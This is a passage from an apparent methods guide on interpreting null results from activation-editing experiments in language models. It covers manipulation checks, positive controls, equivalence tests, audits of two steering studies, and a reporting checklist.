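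Weak edits have an unfair advantage in equivalence tests. They tend to produce smaller average effects, and their standard errors are often smaller too because they change the output on individual prompts less. If a researcher tries several versions of an edit and reports the one with the tightest bound, that version may well be the weakest.

Carmichael's comparison of probes had a related limitation. The nonlinear probes were equivalent to the linear ones when both used the same training settings, but after Carmichael tuned the nonlinear probes' settings, they beat the linear ones by more than the 0.03 margin in six of the seven models where the signal was strong.

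An equivalence test can't show that the edits changed the activations or that the procedure could register a correct report, but Ferrara's study included evidence of both. A linear probe on the activations could tell edited runs from unedited ones with 95.8 percent accuracy in one model and 75.0 percent in the other. In a separate test, a model that Ferrara had trained to report such edits identified all 100 edited runs and all 100 unedited runs.

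## From the checks to a verdict

Researchers may have up to four other findings alongside a null result: the manipulation check, the positive control, the probe readings at later layers and the equivalence test. The table below gives the strongest claim that each pattern of results supports and the experiment to run next. If nobody ran a check, it counts as failed.

| Manipulation check | Positive control | Later layers | Equivalence test | Strongest sentence | Next experiment |
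|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Any result | Any result | Any result | "We did not show that the edit changed the property." | Bring the edit to natural size, then try another direction |
| Passed | No effect | Any result | Any result | "We found no effect, but our setup may be unable to show one." | Find an edit at this site that changes the outcome, or choose another site or outcome |
| Passed | Clear effect | Any result | Inconclusive | "Any average effect is smaller than the tightest bound we can report." | Add templates |
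| Passed | Clear effect | Original value returns | Passed | "The model does not need the property at this site alone." | Edit other positions at the same time, and hold later components at their unedited outputs |
| Passed | Clear effect | New value persists | Passed | "Changing the property here has a negligible average effect on this outcome." | Replace the whole activation, then edit other positions too |

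Researchers should read the columns from left to right and stop at the first problem, since an edit that failed its manipulation check can still pass an equivalence test. Eftekharizadeh also set an order in advance, first checking that the real edit's effect differed from zero and only then interpreting the share of it that a comparison edit reproduced. That share is unstable when the effect is close to zero, and counting failures on the two checks separately would have counted one missing effect twice.

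Changing an edit's strength can be enough to overturn a null result. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) first steered models in seven runs at the same fixed strength, and two runs showed exactly zero effect. When the study set the strength relative to each model's average activation norm, all seven runs showed some change. The changes were small and didn't grow steadily with strength, so the study still drew no causal conclusion.

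A positive control can succeed at one layer even when the layer being tested is the wrong place to intervene. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, a patch that removed harmful content from a request consistently lowered Llama's refusal measure at layers 8, 12 and 14. It barely changed the measure at layer 16 (−0.014), apparently because earlier layers had already determined whether the model would refuse. The same patch had a clear effect on OLMo at layer 16 (−0.62). A researcher who tested Llama only at layer 16 might conclude that refusal doesn't depend on harmful content, and a positive control at layer 12 would not reveal the mistake.

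### The verdict on the invented example

The first edit in the invented example covered only a third of the natural gap. This makes it a failed manipulation, so its null result is no evidence about whether the model uses the activation.

The full-size edit changed the encoded number at "cabinets", and its effect passed the equivalence test with bounds of ±0.4 logits. But the probes at later layers read "singular" again, and changing the number at "key" as well reversed the model's choice of verb.

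The model therefore does use the subject's number, but it does not need the number at "cabinets" alone, at this layer. The full-size edit was a failed intervention as a test of that position, but an incomplete manipulation as a test of whether the model uses number at all.

The narrower claim is about an average, so the position may still matter for some kinds of sentence. The claim still needs a positive control at "cabinets" alone, because the double edit could have worked entirely through "key".

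### An audit of *Lagged Coupling*

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied whether researchers can control a model's output through a property that probes can read, and how this changes during training. The experiment covered four kinds of task and six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at eight stages of training. After only 1,000 training steps, linear probes for the target variable scored at least 0.990, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

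Xun then added a vector of length 1 along the probe's weights. The outcome was the logit of the designated answer minus the highest logit of any other token. Xun compared each effect with the effects of random edits of the same size at the same site:

z = (effect − average effect of random edits) / standard deviation of the random edits' effects

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, z was between −2 and +2, which Xun calls "null-equivalent". No effect was larger than 0.016 logits in either direction, an amount that would change the odds between two answers by 1.6 percent. Xun also fixed the rules in advance, used a continuous outcome and reported every result. This is good evidence that these particular edits did almost nothing to the output.

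The edits' effect on the representation is much less clear. Xun reports no validation probe applied after the edit, and no positive control showing that any edit at these sites could change the answer. By the table's standard, the study didn't show that its edits changed the property.

#### Was the edit large enough?

Xun's main reply to this worry is that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested. That would be convincing if the strengths covered the natural range, but Xun doesn't list them. Xun also notes that the random edits were the same size. This controls for general disturbance, but if an edit of that size is too small to matter, both kinds of edit will do nothing.

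Xun measured the typical size of the activation's component along the probe direction before the edit. This allows a rough comparison for the largest model.

| Pythia-12B | After 1,000 steps | After 143,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Natural component along the probe direction | 0.038 | 2.16 |
| Unit edit as a multiple of that component | 26 | 0.46 |
| How well the model's own answer score separates the labels (0.5 is chance) | 0.524 | 0.909 |
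| z-score of the edit | −0.12 | −0.56 |

Early in training, the edit was very large, but the model could hardly do the task, so there was little behaviour for the variable to control. By the end, the model could do the task, but the edit was less than half the size of the natural component.

This component isn't quite the natural scale, because it includes any offset that the two classes share. If the classes are equally common, the gap between their averages can be at most twice the component's size, which is 4.32 units at the end of training. So the edit might have covered as little as 23 percent of the gap, less than the first edit in the invented example. But if most of the component is a shared offset, the edit might have covered the whole gap.

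Because the outcome was continuous, a small edit should still have shown a small effect. At the end of training, the unit edit changed the 12B model's outcome by about 0.0023 logits. If the effect grows in proportion to the edit, an edit large enough to cross even a 4.32-unit gap would change the outcome by only 0.01 logits. The edit's small size could explain the null result only if the model responds much more strongly to edits above some threshold.

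Thresholds like this do occur. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a direction that stopped the model Gemma 2-2B-it from wrapping its answers in code formatting. At edit strengths below 2.5 the formatting always remained, and above 3.5 it always disappeared. An edit of strength 1 would have given a null result. However, their outcome was simply whether the formatting appeared, so the logits may have been changing at strengths too low to remove it.

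#### Did it point in the right direction?

The direction is a more serious problem. Xun edited along the probe's weights, which may not point in the direction activations move when the property changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the direction that is easiest to read a "filter" and the direction activations naturally move in a "pattern". They differ partly because a probe may give weight to a dimension that has no information about the property in order to cancel noise in a dimension that has some.

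*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared these directions for 150 probes. The median cosine between a probe's weights and the pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The difference between the class averages had a median cosine of 0.99 with the pattern in both models. At a cosine of 0.3, a unit edit along the weights moves the activation only 0.3 units along the pattern. A probe can also put large weight on a direction that has almost no influence on the network's output, which *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls "dead weight".

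High probe accuracy doesn't show that the direction is right. Galeone and colleagues built two directions that each separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was 0.11. Neither was close to the direction they used to make the model decline to answer. Adding one of the two, a difference between class averages, made the model fabricate more answers. So switching from probe weights to class averages would be a sensible next step for Xun, but it might not work either.

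#### What "null-equivalent" leaves out

For each model, Xun calculates a noise floor, the median size of the random edits' effects. It rises from 0.004 logits in the smallest model to 0.033 in the largest. By Xun's rule, an effect below the floor is unresolved. The floors for the two largest models, 0.029 and 0.033, are both above the largest effect in the study, 0.016. If those floors are representative of every training stage, all 16 results for these models are unresolved, which is a weaker verdict than "null-equivalent".

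They include the study's only significant positive result, a z-score of +2.49 for the 12B model after 8,000 steps. It is hard to see how an effect smaller than a typical random one could be so far from the random average. Perhaps the random edits mostly pushed the other way at that stage, or varied much less than usual. Xun doesn't explain how to reconcile the two measures.

A z-score between −2 and +2 means the effect was within the usual range for random edits, but the effect may still not be negligible. In the first two training stages, only four of the twelve z-scores are below −2, so Xun counts the other eight as null-equivalent, but all twelve are negative. If each sign were random and independent, this would happen about once in 4,000 times. The results aren't fully independent, and the pattern was noticed afterwards, but it looks like a small, consistent effect in the wrong direction.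 The 24 z-scores from step 16,000 onwards average +0.30, which is compatible with no difference from random edits.

Xun also infers that later computation increasingly ignores the variable, because the ratio of the edit's effect to the natural component's size stays tiny as the component grows. That ratio isn't evidence of this, because it can fall even if the output's sensitivity to the component stays constant. In that case, the component's contribution is its size multiplied by the sensitivity. The component grew 57-fold in the 12B model, so its contribution would also have grown 57-fold, while the ratio would have fallen 57-fold.

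Xun's more careful claim is that a direction good for reading may not be good for steering, and that the null results don't show that steering is impossible. The data support this for the directions, sites and strengths tested, but they don't show that the models fail to use the variable.

The best next experiment would replace the whole activation at each site with one from an input with the opposite label. If this changed the answer, Xun could test different directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) provides a method that compares a range of directions, from a probe-like one to the difference between class averages, while holding the size of the side effect fixed. If replacing the whole activation didn't change the answer, the site might be too late in the model, or other positions might hold copies of the information.

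### An audit of *The belief-action gap*

Okcu and colleagues drew a much narrower conclusion from a similar null result. Steering their grid-world agent worked in 3.6 percent of cases, no better than a random edit. Replacing a low-dimensional part of the agent's state with the corresponding part from another decision never produced the intended action. They did not conclude that the representation was irrelevant, partly because they had no positive control, such as a steering direction known to work in this model.

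Their other results justify this caution. Replacing the whole state across the 12-token window changed the action in 25.0 percent of cases, and in 20.8 percent of all cases the new action was the one from the other decision. So about five in six of the changed actions matched the other decision, compared with about one in three if the new action had been random. This strengthens the case that the site carries information about the action.

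This also gives a fairer standard for judging the steering. Even replacing everything at the site redirected only about a fifth of decisions, probably because the model could still read the rest of its reasoning. That reasoning had a median length of 1,480 tokens, and the edit covered at most 12. When Okcu and colleagues instead gave the model the reasoning text from another decision, it assigned that decision's action an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67.

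The outcome measure may also have been too coarse. For the activation edits, they report whether the model's preferred action changed, although they could have compared the logits of all four actions. In their text experiments, adding a sentence that recommended the model's second choice always changed the preferred action when the model gave its eventual action a probability below 0.7, but did so only 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A weak activation edit could easily have gone unnoticed where the model was that confident. Steering where the model is less certain and measuring logits would be a more sensitive test.

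Okcu and colleagues don't report sample sizes or confidence intervals for the activation edits. The percentages could come from as few as 28 cases for steering (1/28 is 3.6 percent) and 24 for replacing the whole state (5/24 is 20.8 percent). One success in 28 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 18 percent, close to the 20.8 percent observed for replacing the whole state.

They also report no manipulation check on the action, since their readout measured only how settled the choice was. The null result therefore supports only the claim that this steering direction, at the reported strength, did no better than a random one in their sample, which is close to what they concluded.

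A useful next experiment would be to train a validation probe to read the preferred action, then run the probe after each edit. Another would be to search directly for a vector that produces a chosen action. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) does this for correct answers, adjusting the added vector until the model assigns them a high probability. If a vector found this way worked on new decisions, the original direction was probably a poor choice. If it failed too, adding a single vector at this site may not be enough to control the action.

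### What a paper should report

Some studies report much of what readers need to interpret a null result. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) first confirmed that an edit of strength zero left the output unchanged, that stronger edits had larger effects, and that these effects reached the output. It then tried seven ways of choosing a direction. The outputs changed, but not in the intended way, so the failure probably wasn't caused by broken code or one unlucky choice of direction.

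*Represented but misread* is a good example of how to choose controls. It tested whether language models use the information in their activations that distinguishes human from AI writing. Its comparison edits used 50 random directions drawn from the main ways activations vary within each class, and 50 differences between random halves of the same class. Its positive control was the direction along which the model's own answers vary.

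By contrast, Ferrara describes small early runs that had neither edits of several sizes nor a probe reading. With only 20 to 24 pairs per model, they couldn't show whether a model was unable to report edits or the test was too insensitive.

A paper reporting a null result from an edit should include:

- the exact claim, the smallest effect of interest and the reason for choosing it, with a note of whether the researchers fixed these before seeing the results
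- the site, the formula for the edit, the method used to find its direction, and every strength tested, expressed relative to the natural scale
- completeness and selectivity from a separate validation probe, over all the prompts and not just those on which the edit worked
- the effects of positive controls at the same site, including one about as large as the smallest effect of interest
- the effects of several comparison edits, with the size of the change each one actually made
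- probe readings at later layers, and the results of editing other likely positions at the same time
- the average effect with a confidence interval that allows for shared templates, the equivalence test or tightest bound, and the spread of effects across prompts
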